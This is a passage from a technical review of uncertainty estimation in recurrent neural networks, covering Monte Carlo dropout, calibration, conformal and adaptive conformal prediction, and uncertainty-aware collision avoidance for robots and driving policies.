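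Sapkota and colleagues handle the two kinds of uncertainty separately. To represent chance, they generate many random ground motions or wind records and draw uncertain properties of the structure, such as its damping, from assumed distributions. The LSTM receives the load step by step, with the structural properties repeated at every step, and returns one displacement history for each combination of load and properties. To estimate uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, they use Monte Carlo dropout, running the network 100 times on each input and calculating a 95 per cent interval around the mean prediction.

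They tested this on a simple oscillator, a six-storey building in an earthquake and a 37-storey steel frame in wind. For the tall frame, they used 750 simulations for training, 50 to check for overfitting and 200 for testing. They first compressed the frame's motion into three patterns that capture 99.99 per cent of the signal, and training then took about 70 minutes. Predicted peak displacements on the test set were very close to the simulated ones. The intervals were much wider for strain in a single column than for the displacement of a floor. This makes sense because strain is calculated from the displacements and magnifies small errors in them.

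The study's intervals do not reflect uncertainty in the recurrent weights, which stay fixed. Sapkota and colleagues explain that a recurrent network must keep the same dropout mask at all time steps, but in all three cases they apply dropout only to the fully connected layer that follows the LSTM, at a rate of 20 per cent. All 100 passes therefore share one hidden-state history. If that history misrepresents how far the frame has already yielded, every pass contains the same error and the interval may not widen to alert an engineer. Methods from before 2015 also kept noise out of the recurrent loop.

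The researchers also don't report how often the simulated response falls inside the 95 per cent intervals they plot. They could have counted this for the two larger structures, since they had 200 test simulations for each.

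## Can a recurrent network's confidence be trusted on new data?

A 95 per cent interval should contain about 95 per cent of later outcomes, and we can test this by counting how many it contains. Zhu and Laptev (2017) did so in *Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber* for an LSTM that forecast daily trips in eight North American cities. The network used the previous 28 days of data to predict the next day. They trained it on three years of data, validated it on the next four months and tested it on the last eight months.

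The network has two parts. An LSTM encoder compresses the 28 days into a vector, and a feedforward network turns that vector, together with information about holidays, into a forecast. Zhu and Laptev ran it $B$ times with dropout, sharing each mask across time steps in the LSTM. They then added a noise term, the average squared error on the $V$ validation examples:

$$\eta^2=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\hat y_b-\bar y)^2+\frac1V\sum_{v=1}^{V}(y_v-\hat y_v)^2$$

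The 95 per cent interval is the forecast plus or minus $1.96\,\eta$. The table shows how often the true number of trips fell inside it.

| What the interval includes | Average coverage | Lowest city | Highest city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout after the LSTM only | 78.2% | 71.9% | 85.9% |
| Dropout in the LSTM as well | 90.6% | 80.2% | 95.8% |
| Both, plus the noise term | 95.2% | 90.5% | 99.2% |

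The model in the first row applies dropout in the same places as Sapkota and colleagues' building model, and its intervals missed the true value more than four times as often as they should have. Some shortfall in coverage is expected when intervals leave out noise, but extending dropout to the LSTM was enough to raise coverage by 12 percentage points. Zhu and Laptev attribute this gain to inputs unlike the training data, but their test cannot distinguish this from the simpler explanation that more dropout widens the intervals.

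The noise term is the same every day because it comes from the average error over four months, so only the dropout term can widen the interval on a day that is hard to predict. It did so on New Year's Eve, which had by far the highest uncertainty of the six holidays examined. But the paper reports coverage by city, not separately for holidays, so the average of 95.2 per cent could include many misses on holidays, when coverage matters most.

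Uber used the intervals to detect faults in its services, triggering an alarm whenever a measured quantity fell outside its interval. On 100 labelled examples, the system caught all 17 real anomalies and raised four false alarms.

### Alarms in a chemical plant

Sun, Paiva and colleagues (2019), in *Fault Detection and Identification Using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied the same idea to industrial plants. They trained a recurrent network with shared-mask dropout on normal operation only. At each step the network predicts the next reading of every sensor and control setting, and repeated passes give a mean prediction $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $S$, which includes a term for noise. The system then measures how far the actual reading $x$ is from the prediction:

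$$M^2=(x-\mu)^{\top}S^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

Dividing by the covariance makes a given error count for more where the passes agree than where they vary. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that about 5 per cent of normal readings would exceed it.

They tested the system on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant with 52 variables and 21 programmed faults. The plant's own controls fully compensate for three of these faults, so an alarm would only distract the operators. On these three, the network raised an alarm for 5 to 7 per cent of readings, close to its false-alarm rate. The most sensitive comparison method was a full version of dynamic principal component analysis (PCA), which models linear correlations between variables over time. It raised an alarm for 21 to 37 per cent of readings.

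The network raised fewer alarms but also missed some faulty readings. The full dynamic PCA did at least as well on 17 of the 18 faults that need attention, and on one of them it flagged 93 per cent of readings against the network's 75. A reduced version of PCA raised fewer alarms than the full one but missed much more, with a detection rate as low as 25 per cent on a fault where the network reached 88. All the comparison methods were forms of PCA, so the experiment doesn't separate the contribution of the network's uncertainty estimate from that of its memory. The best network for this plant was also linear, without the gates of an LSTM.

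The network detected both foaming episodes that operators had recorded in two months of data from a real gas-treatment tower. Two events are too few to estimate a detection rate. Sun and colleagues add that conditions in a real plant evolve and that training data are unlikely to cover every normal mode of operation. A harmless change of mode could therefore set off the alarm, and they recommend updating the model while it runs.

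LSTMs with Monte Carlo dropout have since become a standard baseline. *From Causal Discovery to Dynamic Causal Inference in Neural Time Series* (2026), for example, uses one with dropout on the hidden state.

### When the inputs change

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained a small LSTM to sort internet newsgroup posts into ten topics. It correctly classified 95.5 per cent of new posts from those topics. They then gave it posts from ten other topics and text from an unrelated collection. No answer could be correct for either group, so a good method would spread its probabilities widely across the original ten topics.

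Only an ensemble of ten LSTMs was consistently more uncertain about the posts from other topics than about familiar ones. Monte Carlo dropout separated familiar from unfamiliar text better than a single ordinary network. Methods that treated only the last layer as uncertain gave more confident wrong answers than the ordinary network, especially on the unrelated text. This is further reason to doubt intervals from dropout placed only after an LSTM. The researchers also struggled to make learned weight distributions work in LSTMs.

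Another method in the comparison was temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's scores by a constant before the softmax. Engineers choose the constant so that confidence matches accuracy on validation data. Temperature scaling barely raised uncertainty on the unfamiliar posts, because the constant corrects an average error on the old inputs and stays the same when the inputs change. Suppose a two-class network often gives log-odds of 4, a confidence of 0.98, but is right in only 90 per cent of those cases on validation data. Dividing by 1.82 lowers the log-odds to 2.2 and the confidence to 0.90, which matches the accuracy. If the network still gives log-odds of 4 on new inputs but is right only 60 per cent of the time, its stated confidence remains 0.90.

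Calibration depends on both the network and the population of inputs, because the share of difficult cases at a given confidence can differ between populations.

Ovadia and colleagues measured the calibration of convolutional networks on photographs under 80 combinations of distortion and severity. The median expected calibration error was 0.049 with temperature scaling, close to the 0.037 with an ensemble. At the 75th percentile, where the distortions did more damage, the errors were 0.180 and 0.110. In another task, predicting clicks on advertisements, temperature scaling gave a worse median Brier score than no correction.

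Even ensembles become less reliable as new data differ more from the training data. In a test on bacterial DNA, where some samples belonged to classes absent from training, the best method was right less than 65 per cent of the time when its confidence was 0.9 or more. A system that must recognise unfamiliar situations, such as a robot avoiding collisions, may therefore need a separate novelty detector.

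### Disagreement about one patient

A network can also be well calibrated on familiar data yet unreliable for an individual case. In *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records*, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2019) trained 200 LSTMs to predict whether a patient in intensive care would die in hospital. The networks differed only in their random seed.

The 200 networks were almost interchangeable by the usual measures. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a network assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, averaged 0.862 on the test set, with a standard deviation of 0.003 across the networks. Expected calibration error averaged 0.016. For some patients, however, the predicted risk of death varied by as much as 57.5 percentage points from one network to another.

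Calibration allows this because it concerns groups of patients. Suppose there are two warning signs, each present in half of all patients and independent of the other. The death rate is 5 per cent with neither sign, 25 per cent with exactly one and 45 per cent with both. One model uses only the first sign and another uses only the second:

| Signs present | True death rate | Model using sign 1 | Model using sign 2 |
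|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| Sign 1 only | 25% | 35% | 15% |
| Sign 2 only | 25% | 15% | 35% |
| Both | 45% | 35% | 35% |

Both models are perfectly calibrated. Of the patients to whom the first model assigns a risk of 35 per cent, half have a true rate of 25 per cent and half have a rate of 45 per cent, which averages 35. The models are also equally accurate, but their predictions differ for half of all patients. If doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is above 30 per cent, the choice of model determines whether that half receives treatment.

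Dusenberry and colleagues found the same effect on decisions. They gave each network its own threshold, set to catch 70 per cent of the patients who died. In their illustration, the networks nearly all agreed about one patient but were sharply divided about another. Across the 200 networks, those that did better for men tended to do worse for women, with a correlation of −0.44.

Averaging the networks improves the prediction, but the doctor still can't see how much they disagree unless the spread is reported too. The 200 networks have about 1.2 billion weights in total. For the four patients they plotted, the researchers obtained a similar spread from a single network with 7.2 million. That network learned distributions only for its embeddings, which turn medications, test results and words in clinical notes into vectors. Rare words had the widest distributions. A network with uncertainty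 only in its output layer was the least accurate of the Bayesian variants on both hospital datasets, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve.

The study shows that the networks disagree and that their disagreement can change a decision. It doesn't measure whether the networks are wrong more often about the patients they disagree on. A hospital would need to know this before using disagreement to decide when to request a second opinion.

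### Conformal prediction for sequences

The noise term at Uber used past errors to widen an interval. Conformal prediction uses past errors alone, and comes with a guarantee. For a network that predicts one number at the end of a sequence, it works as follows:

1. Train the network and fix its weights.
2. Run it on $m$ further sequences, called the calibration set, and record the size of each error.
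3. Sort the errors and take the one at rank $\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the smallest. Call it $q$.
4. For a new sequence, report the prediction plus or minus $q$.

Here $\alpha$ is the acceptable rate of misses and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration sequences and $\alpha=0.1$, $q$ is the 90th smallest error. The guarantee requires the calibration sequences and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ ranks, so it is no larger than $q$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This holds even for a bad network, though its large errors make the intervals wide.

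Stankeviciute, Alaa and van der Schaar extended the method in 2021 to recurrent networks that forecast several steps ahead. As *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) explains, they treat each step as a separate prediction with its own list of errors, and make each interval wide enough for the whole forecast to hold. They rely on the union bound, which means that the probability of at least one of several things going wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. If all the intervals in a 10-step forecast must hold with 90 per cent probability, each step can have a miss rate of only 1 per cent.

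This requires a lot of calibration data. *EMForecaster* (2025), a forecasting system for wireless networks, gives the rank for $k$ steps as $\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha/k)\rceil$, where $m$ is the number of calibration sequences. For a 10-step forecast with $\alpha = 0.1$, 98 sequences give a rank of 99 × 0.99 = 98.01, rounded up to 99. There are only 98 errors, so the interval must be infinite. With 99 sequences the rank is exactly 99, and $q$ is the largest error. A 100-step forecast at the same level would need 999 sequences.

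The union bound holds however the errors at different steps are related, but it can make intervals wider than necessary. If errors were independent, each step would need 98.95 per cent coverage, so 99 per cent intervals would be almost as narrow as possible. Forecast errors usually persist, however. If a forecast that misses its interval at one step misses at every step, 90 per cent coverage per step would be enough, and with normally distributed errors the 99 per cent intervals would be 57 per cent wider than needed.

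Exchangeability is often reasonable when each sequence comes from a different patient and the hospital's patients and practices stay much the same. It is harder to defend for segments of one long recording, because neighbouring segments resemble each other and their order carries information. It fails when the process changes. If a machine wears out and the standard deviation of its bell-shaped errors doubles, an interval that used to cover 90 per cent of outcomes covers only 59 per cent. The new errors tend to be larger, so they are no longer equally likely to take any rank among the old ones.

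Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average over sequences. Coverage of 90 per cent could mean 97.5 per cent for the easiest four-fifths of patients and 60 per cent for the rest. Conformal prediction therefore doesn't remove the problem that Dusenberry and colleagues found with individual patients. A robot can still use the size of a conformal set to decide when to ask a person.

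### Adjusting to a changing process

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop exchangeability and correct the intervals as outcomes arrive. Their method replaces the fixed miss rate $\alpha$ in the calculation with a working value $\alpha_t$, which changes after every step:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the adjustment. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it slightly. With a target of $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.05$, a sudden change might produce these steps:

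| Step | $\alpha_t$ | Nominal coverage | Outcome | $\alpha_{t+1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90% | inside | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 89.5% | outside | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 94% | outside | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 98.5% | outside | −0.030 |
| 5 | −0.030 | every value | inside | −0.025 |

When $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the interval includes every possible value, so it can't miss but gives the user no information. When $\alpha_t$ rises above 1, the interval is empty and always misses. One miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.045 and nine hits raise it by the same amount, so $\alpha_t$ can stay level only if one outcome in ten is a miss.

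The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After $T$ steps,

$$\text{number of misses}-\alpha T=\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma}$$

Since $\alpha_t$ stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, the right-hand side is bounded, while $T$ keeps growing. In the example, 1,000 steps must contain between 81 and 103 misses. This holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one an opponent chooses to defeat the method.

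However, the misses may all come in a row. If the process runs for 180 steps without a miss, $\alpha_t$ climbs from 0.1 to 1 and the intervals become very narrow. The next 23 outcomes could then all fall outside their intervals without the total exceeding the bound. For a vehicle, those 23 steps might be the only ones on which the interval mattered. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one, since coverage holds only on average over the stream of data. A method with no forecasting ability could satisfy this guarantee by giving an interval that contains everything nine times out of ten and an empty interval the tenth time.

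Much of the later work concerns the step size $\gamma$. With a large $\gamma$, the intervals adapt quickly but fluctuate, while with a small one they may take hundreds of steps to recover from a change. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès adjust $\gamma$ as the data arrive, and prove results about performance over every stretch of a chosen length as well as over the whole record. Zaffran and colleagues (2022) run the method with several step sizes at once and combine the intervals. Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) let the step size shrink over time, which suits a process that becomes stable.

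*Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2026) extends the approach to forecasts several steps ahead and adds a correction for bias. Bias makes symmetric intervals wider than necessary. If a network's forecasts are always about 5 units too low, the interval has to widen by about 5 units on both sides, although only the upper side needs to be extended. Forecasting further ahead also delays feedback, because the error in a ten-step forecast is known only ten steps later. By then the system has issued nine more forecasts whose intervals don't account for that error.

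## What changes when a robot weighs its own uncertainty?

A robot that learns to avoid obstacles by trial and error has to hit some of them first. Fast collisions can wreck the robot, but slow ones do little harm. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) therefore made a robot move slowly where its collision predictor was uncertain and let it speed up as the predictor improved.

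### Slowing down

On their small drone, the predictor is a feedforward network that receives a camera image of 16 by 16 pixels and a planned sequence of velocity commands. It outputs the probability that the drone will collide while carrying them out. At each step a controller scores 190 straight flights at different angles and speeds, executes the first command of the cheapest one, and then plans again. This way of choosing actions is called model predictive control. The cost of a flight at velocity $v$ is

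$$C=C_{\text{task}}+\lambda_{\text{coll}}\,\tilde P\,\|v\|^2,\qquad \tilde P=L\big(\mathbb E[f]+\lambda_{\text{std}}\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(f)}\big)$$

where $f$ is the log-odds of a collision and $L$ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. The mean and variance of $f$ come from several networks trained on resampled data, each run with dropout. The weight $\lambda_{\text{std}}$ sets how much the spread raises the collision estimate.

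Kahn and colleagues measure the spread in the log-odds because the logistic function shrinks differences between probabilities near 0 and 1. Suppose two networks give log-odds of −3 and −9. Their mean is −6 and their standard deviation is 3, so with $\lambda_{\text{std}}=2$ the cautious estimate is $L(-6+2\times 3)=L(0)=0.5$. If both networks had given −6, the estimate would have been 0.0025. Log-odds of −3 and −9 correspond to probabilities of 0.047 and 0.0001, and the mean of these probabilities plus two standard deviations is only 0.07.

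This difference has a large effect on speed. Suppose the target speed is 1.6 metres per second, the task cost is the squared shortfall from that target, and $\lambda_{\text{coll}}=10$. If the collision estimate doesn't depend on speed, the optimal speed is $1.6/(1+10\tilde P)$. This is 1.56 metres per second when the networks agree and 0.27 when they disagree, even though the mean log-odds are the same in both cases.

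In simulation, a drone that ignored uncertainty came close to its target speed by the end of training but had high-speed collisions while learning. With the uncertainty term, the drone collided at lower speeds. Setting $\lambda_{\text{std}}$ too high made the drone learn more slowly and fly worse at the end of training.

To test whether any penalty on speed would make the drone safer, Kahn and colleagues replaced the spread with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer and reduced performance. A constant of 100, which makes the controller treat a collision as nearly certain everywhere, improved safety but made the drone fly far too cautiously. Raising $\lambda_{\text{coll}}$ didn't help either, presumably because it has little effect where the predictor wrongly predicts a collision probability close to zero. The benefit therefore depended on where the networks disagreed.

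The tests on real machines were small. A commercial drone learned to fly around a single obstacle, starting from six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. With $\lambda_{\text{std}}=2$ it had substantially fewer collisions in training, especially fast ones, but its final performance was worse. The researchers suggest that it may have settled for a poor strategy because nothing encouraged it to look for a better one, or that its uncertainty estimates may have been too high. Over two runs of roughly 15 minutes' driving each, a radio-controlled car had 13 per cent fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second and drove about as well as it did without the uncertainty term.

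### Choosing a direction around pedestrians

Slowing down is not always safe when the obstacle moves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) gives the example of a vehicle on a highway. The paper extends the method to pedestrians and removes speed from the uncertainty penalty, so that the robot would steer away from uncertain regions instead of slowing down.

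Their predictor is recurrent because a pedestrian's intentions show only in a history of movements. Five LSTMs of 16 units each receive the recent positions and velocities of the pedestrian, the robot's own past actions and one candidate movement. Each network makes 20 passes with different dropout masks, which gives 100 collision probabilities for each of 11 candidate headings. The controller picks the movement with the lowest value of

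$$200\operatorname{Var}(p)+25\,\mathbb E[p]+2\,t_{\text{goal}}$$

where $p$ is the collision probability and $t_{\text{goal}}$ is the estimated time to the goal. It follows that movement for one step and then runs the networks again. Drawing the 100 samples took 32 milliseconds on average.

Consider a direct path with a mean collision probability of 0.10, a variance of 0.02 and a time of 4, and a detour with a mean of 0.12, a variance of 0.002 and a time of 5:

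| Path | Variance cost | Collision cost | Time cost | Total | Total without variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4.0 | 2.5 | 8.0 | 14.5 | 10.5 |
| Detour | 0.4 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 13.4 | 13.0 |

The robot takes the detour even though it is slower and its mean collision probability is slightly higher. Without the variance term it would take the direct path. The choice changes when the variance of the direct path passes 0.0145, a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. (The mean already averages over the networks' disagreement, so whether to charge for disagreement again is a separate question.)

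Lütjens and colleagues compute the variance of the collision probability itself, which Kahn and colleagues had avoided. A probability with mean $m$ can't have a variance above $m(1-m)$. When the mean is 0.01, the variance penalty is therefore less than 2, which is the penalty for one extra unit of time. For the two networks with log-odds of −3 and −9, it is 0.11. The penalty is large when some passes predict a collision and others don't, but very small when every pass gives a low probability, even if they disagree about how low.

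### From seeking uncertainty to avoiding it

A robot that avoids uncertainty from the start may never try the movements that would reduce it. Lütjens and colleagues therefore begin training with a variance weight of −50,000 and raise it linearly to 200. At the start, the direct path in the example scores −989.5 and the detour −87. The robot picks the lower score, so it takes the direct path, where its networks disagree more. The weight stays below zero for 99.6 per cent of the schedule, so almost all of the training is exploration, and the robot avoids such paths only at the end.

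They tested the schedule with a fixed obstacle between the robot and its goal. When the obstacle was far from the starting point, the robot learned to avoid it with or without the schedule. When it was close, 80 per cent of runs with a constant weight ended in a collision, because early in training the collision predictions were uninformative and the time penalty favoured going straight ahead. With the rising weight, the robot found a better route. The schedule addresses the poor strategies that Kahn and colleagues had reported, but it increases risk early in training, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be on a street.

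### What the variance detected

Lütjens and colleagues trained the robot with one moving obstacle that cooperated in avoiding collisions, and then interfered with its observations. They report the variance summed over all 11 movements. Dividing by 11 gives the average for one movement:

| Test condition | Variance, summed | Average per movement |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.363 | 0.033 |
| Noise added to positions and velocities | 0.820 | 0.075 |
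| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | 0.125 |
| Observations dropped with 20% probability | 1.93 | 0.175 |
| Position hidden | 2.41 | 0.219 |

Every disturbance raised the variance. With the position hidden, it came close to 0.25, the largest possible variance of a probability, which occurs only when half the networks' passes output 0 and half output 1.

However, a sum over movements can't show whether the uncertainty estimates help the robot choose which way to turn. If the variance rises by the same amount for all 11 movements, every cost rises equally and the choice stays the same. The evidence on direction comes from illustrations. In one, a simpler network was trained only with obstacles on the robot's right. It made wrong predictions for an obstacle on the left, but its uncertainty was highest for movements toward that obstacle.

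With added noise, hidden positions or hidden velocities, the robot collided less often than one trained with a variance weight of zero. With dropped observations, the two collided about equally often, though the robot without the variance term took longer to reach its goal. The paper shows these results in a chart and gives no numbers in the text. Setting the weight to zero throughout training removes the early exploration as well as the later caution, so the two robots may have learned from different experience. Training both robots on the same schedule and removing the variance term only at test time would have separated the two effects.

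The uncertainty did not rise significantly when Lütjens and colleagues replaced the cooperative obstacle with an uncooperative one, although this kind of case had motivated the work. Their opening example is an uncooperative pedestrian riding a small vehicle. They suggest that such behaviour may not have been new to the network, because cooperative agents also move in a straight line when they are far away. They also mention that dropout is known to be overconfident.

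If the first explanation is right, adding more networks would not necessarily help. Someone who walks straight ahead produces familiar observations until the point where a cooperative person would have stepped aside, and by then the robot may have little room left. The difference lies in how the person will react, and the networks have no data in which people react that way.

### A variance for every weight

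Benatan and Pyzer-Knapp (2019) doubted the uncertainty estimates from the five LSTMs. In *Fully Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, they replaced the LSTMs with one recurrent network that computes its uncertainty in a single pass, using a method from *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Hernández-Lobato and Adams, 2015).

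Probabilistic backpropagation stores a mean and a variance for every weight and passes both through the network. If a weight has mean $m_w$ and variance $v_w$, and its input has mean $m_z$ and variance $v_z$, their product has mean $m_wm_z$ and variance

$$m_w^2v_z+v_wm_z^2+v_wv_z$$

A weight of 2 with variance 0.1, applied to an input of 3 with variance 0.5, gives a mean of 6 and a variance of 2 + 0.9 + 0.05 = 2.95. The network adds up such terms at each unit. After a ReLU unit, which turns negative values into zero, it replaces the resulting distribution with a bell curve of the same mean and variance. At the output it computes $Z$, the probability density that it gives to the correct answer, and updates each weight by

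$$m\leftarrow m+v\,\frac{\partial\log Z}{\partial m},\qquad v\leftarrow v-v^2\left[\Big(\frac{\partial\log Z}{\partial m}\Big)^2-2\,\frac{\partial\log Z}{\partial v}\right]$$

The variance acts as a learning rate, so an uncertain weight changes more than a well-established one, and no one has to tune a step size.

The simplest case is a single unknown number with mean 0 and variance 1, measured once as 2 with a noise variance of 1. The update gives a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, as Bayes' rule requires. But on a second pass through the data, the method treats the same measurement as a new one, and the variance falls to 0.33. After 40 passes it would be 0.024. Hernández-Lobato and Adams warn that too many passes make the variance too small, and recommend the method for large datasets that need few passes. In their experiments, the variances were good enough to guide the choice of new training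 examples on several datasets. On a dataset of yacht hull resistance, choosing examples by variance gave a test error of 4.06, compared with 5.39 for random choice.

Benatan and Pyzer-Knapp use a simple recurrent network, without an LSTM's gates, and give each input and recurrent weight a mean and a variance. They call the result fully Bayesian, though the method is an approximation that treats the weights as independent and normally distributed. Their printed equation for the recurrent variance contains only products of two variances. Read literally, it omits the term $v_wm_z^2$, which carries a weight's uncertainty into the output even when the input is known exactly. The equation may be shorthand, but it leaves some doubt about what the network computed.

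They trained both methods with a cooperative obstacle. In the test, the obstacle started at random positions and moved straight to its goal without avoiding the robot. They also added noise or deleted some of the eight observations in each input. The controller again used a variance weight of 200 and a collision weight of 25, with a weight of 3 on the distance to the goal. The table gives the average variance for each method and, in brackets, how much that variance adds to the cost.

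| Test condition | Probabilistic backpropagation | LSTM ensemble with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.002 (0.4) | 0.001 (0.2) |
| New behaviour | 0.003 (0.6) | 0.001 (0.2) |
| New behaviour and noise | 0.006 (1.2) | 0.001 (0.2) |
| New behaviour and five observations deleted | 0.039 (7.8) | 0.007 (1.4) |

The new network had no collisions under training conditions. On new behaviour it had fewer collisions than the ensemble and passed the obstacle at a greater distance. It took 30 milliseconds to make a prediction, while the ensemble took 120 when its passes ran one after another.

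Benatan and Pyzer-Knapp attribute the safer behaviour to better uncertainty estimates, but their averages give little support to this for new behaviour alone. The variance rose by 0.001, which adds 0.2 to the cost, the same as a 0.8-percentage-point rise in collision probability. The averages could hide rare large values that changed particular decisions. But the new network also made fewer false predictions of a collision, so better predictions, rather than the variance, could explain much of its advantage.

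### Why the two comparisons differ

Neither Lütjens and colleagues nor Benatan and Pyzer-Knapp found a clear rise in the LSTM ensemble's uncertainty when the obstacle stopped cooperating. Their results for disturbed observations differ, and much of the difference is in scale. When observations went missing, the ensemble's variance rose about fivefold in the first paper and about sevenfold in the second, though the second also changed the obstacle's behaviour and deleted more of the data. The variance started at about 0.033 per movement in the first paper and 0.001 in the second. The papers may not have averaged in quite the same way, but this thirtyfold gap is too large to ignore. Benatan and Pyzer-Knapp kept the uncertainty weight of 200 that Lütjens and colleagues had chosen for their own simulator. With variances this small, the uncertainty term had almost no effect on the ensemble's controller.

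The output layer may explain why the variances were so small. Benatan and Pyzer-Knapp gave the ensemble a ReLU output and trained it with squared error. If all 100 passes produce negative values before the ReLU, it turns them all into zeros, so the variance is zero however much those values differed. This is a harsher form of the flattening that led Kahn and colleagues to measure the spread earlier in the network. The ensemble's average log-likelihood was about −210,000 under training conditions, which is possible only if some wrong predictions had almost no variance. This is worse than its score of about −62,000 on new behaviour, which suggests a fault in the set-up as well as overconfidence in the method.

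The disturbances also differed in size, with a standard deviation of half a metre in the first paper and 0.005 in the second, where the two agents start 0.5 apart. The networks also learned from different data, because the second paper's variance weight started near zero instead of at the first paper's −50,000, and random actions provided the exploration.

Simulations with one robot, one obstacle and 16 units per network can show that a variance term changes the path the robot chooses, and they can reveal a failure, as they did with uncooperative obstacles. They can't rank estimators in general when the result depends on an output layer or a copied weight. They also don't give a collision rate for a pavement, where several people move at once and react to one another.

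### Later work on navigation and driving

Several later systems account for uncertainty in forecasts of where people will go. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) passes an ensemble's pedestrian forecasts to a model predictive controller and uses recorded pedestrian data to compare ways of constraining the controller. *SoNIC* (2024) measures the uncertainty of pedestrian forecasts with adaptive conformal inference and uses it to guide a learned policy. *Socially Aware Robot Crowd Navigation via Online Uncertainty-Driven Risk Adaptation* (2025) is closer to the earlier design, using an ensemble to predict the risk at each candidate waypoint.

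Flögel, Gómez Villafañe and colleagues (2024) tested the two estimators most directly in *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They measured uncertainty about the robot's chosen heading and speed, instead of about a collision. The robot's policy network has a two-layer LSTM and was trained with one simulated pedestrian. They compared 20 dropout passes with an ensemble of 20 networks under four kinds of change. When uncertainty was high and a person was near, the robot switched to a conventional collision-avoidance program. The second and third columns give the relative rise in heading uncertainty for each unit of disturbance, and the last two give the share of collisions that the switch prevented.

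| Change from training | Rise, dropout | Rise, ensemble | Prevented, dropout | Prevented, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy observations | 2.00 | 0.18 | 100% | 79% |
| Noisy actions | 0.67 | 0.16 | 6% | 0% |
| Faster pedestrians | 0.25 | 0 | 56% | 16% |
| More pedestrians | 1.99 | 0.82 | 81% | 59% |

When pedestrians moved at eight times their normal speed, the dropout estimate of uncertainty rose to 2.75 times its usual level, while the ensemble's did not change. For text and photographs, by contrast, Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles did better than dropout. One likely reason for the difference is that separately trained policies can disagree even in familiar situations, for example when one has learned to pass people on the left and another on the right. Consistent with this, Flögel and colleagues found that the ensemble's uncertainty was always high. They also raised the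 dropout rate from 10 per cent in training to 50 per cent in testing, and report that the result depends on choosing this rate well. They set the alarm thresholds by hand after studying the same kinds of disturbance. A learned collision predictor, inspired by that of Lütjens and colleagues, worked well only for noisy actions.

*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty to create difficult driving situations during training. All the simulated road users share one LSTM policy with dropout. In each episode, half of them earn an extra reward when the uncertainty of their three nearest neighbours rises, while the other half learn to drive among them. The reward is for the change in uncertainty because an agent could earn a reward for its level by staying close to a neighbour that was already uncertain. After training,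 every agent drives normally and the system no longer computes uncertainty. This method gives the policy practice with uncooperative behaviour, which earlier work had hoped to recognise when it appeared.

The policy outscored ordinary self-play on two driving datasets on which it had not trained, by 99.12 per cent to 97.97 on one and 82.39 to 78.03 on the other. The score is meant to be the share of agents that reach their goal without colliding. On new maps from the training dataset, the score rose from 99.29 to 99.41 per cent, but the collision rate also rose, from 1.92 to 2.25 per cent. These figures can't all describe the same episodes in the same way, because if 2.25 per cent of agents collided, at most 97.75 per cent could have reached the goal without a collision. The paper doesn't resolve this, so the scores are weak evidence of safer driving.

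Marvi and colleagues also tested whether the uncertainty estimate predicts failure, which the two pedestrian papers had not measured directly. They divided about 113,000 simulated drives into tenths by uncertainty. In the most uncertain tenth, the car collided, left the road or did not reach the goal in 14.96 per cent of drives, compared with 1.01 per cent in the least uncertain tenth. This is good evidence that the estimate ranks situations by difficulty, but the maps came from the dataset used for training. The researchers did not repeat the measurement on the other two datasets, where a driver would need a warning more.

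## How does an agent estimate uncertainty about long-term value, and use it to explore?

The collision predictors of Kahn, Lütjens and their colleagues cover only the next few steps. An agent with a distant goal also needs to know how uncertain it is about the total reward that follows an action. Its Q-function estimates this total, but the uncertainty of that estimate is harder to obtain than the uncertainty of a forecast or a class label.

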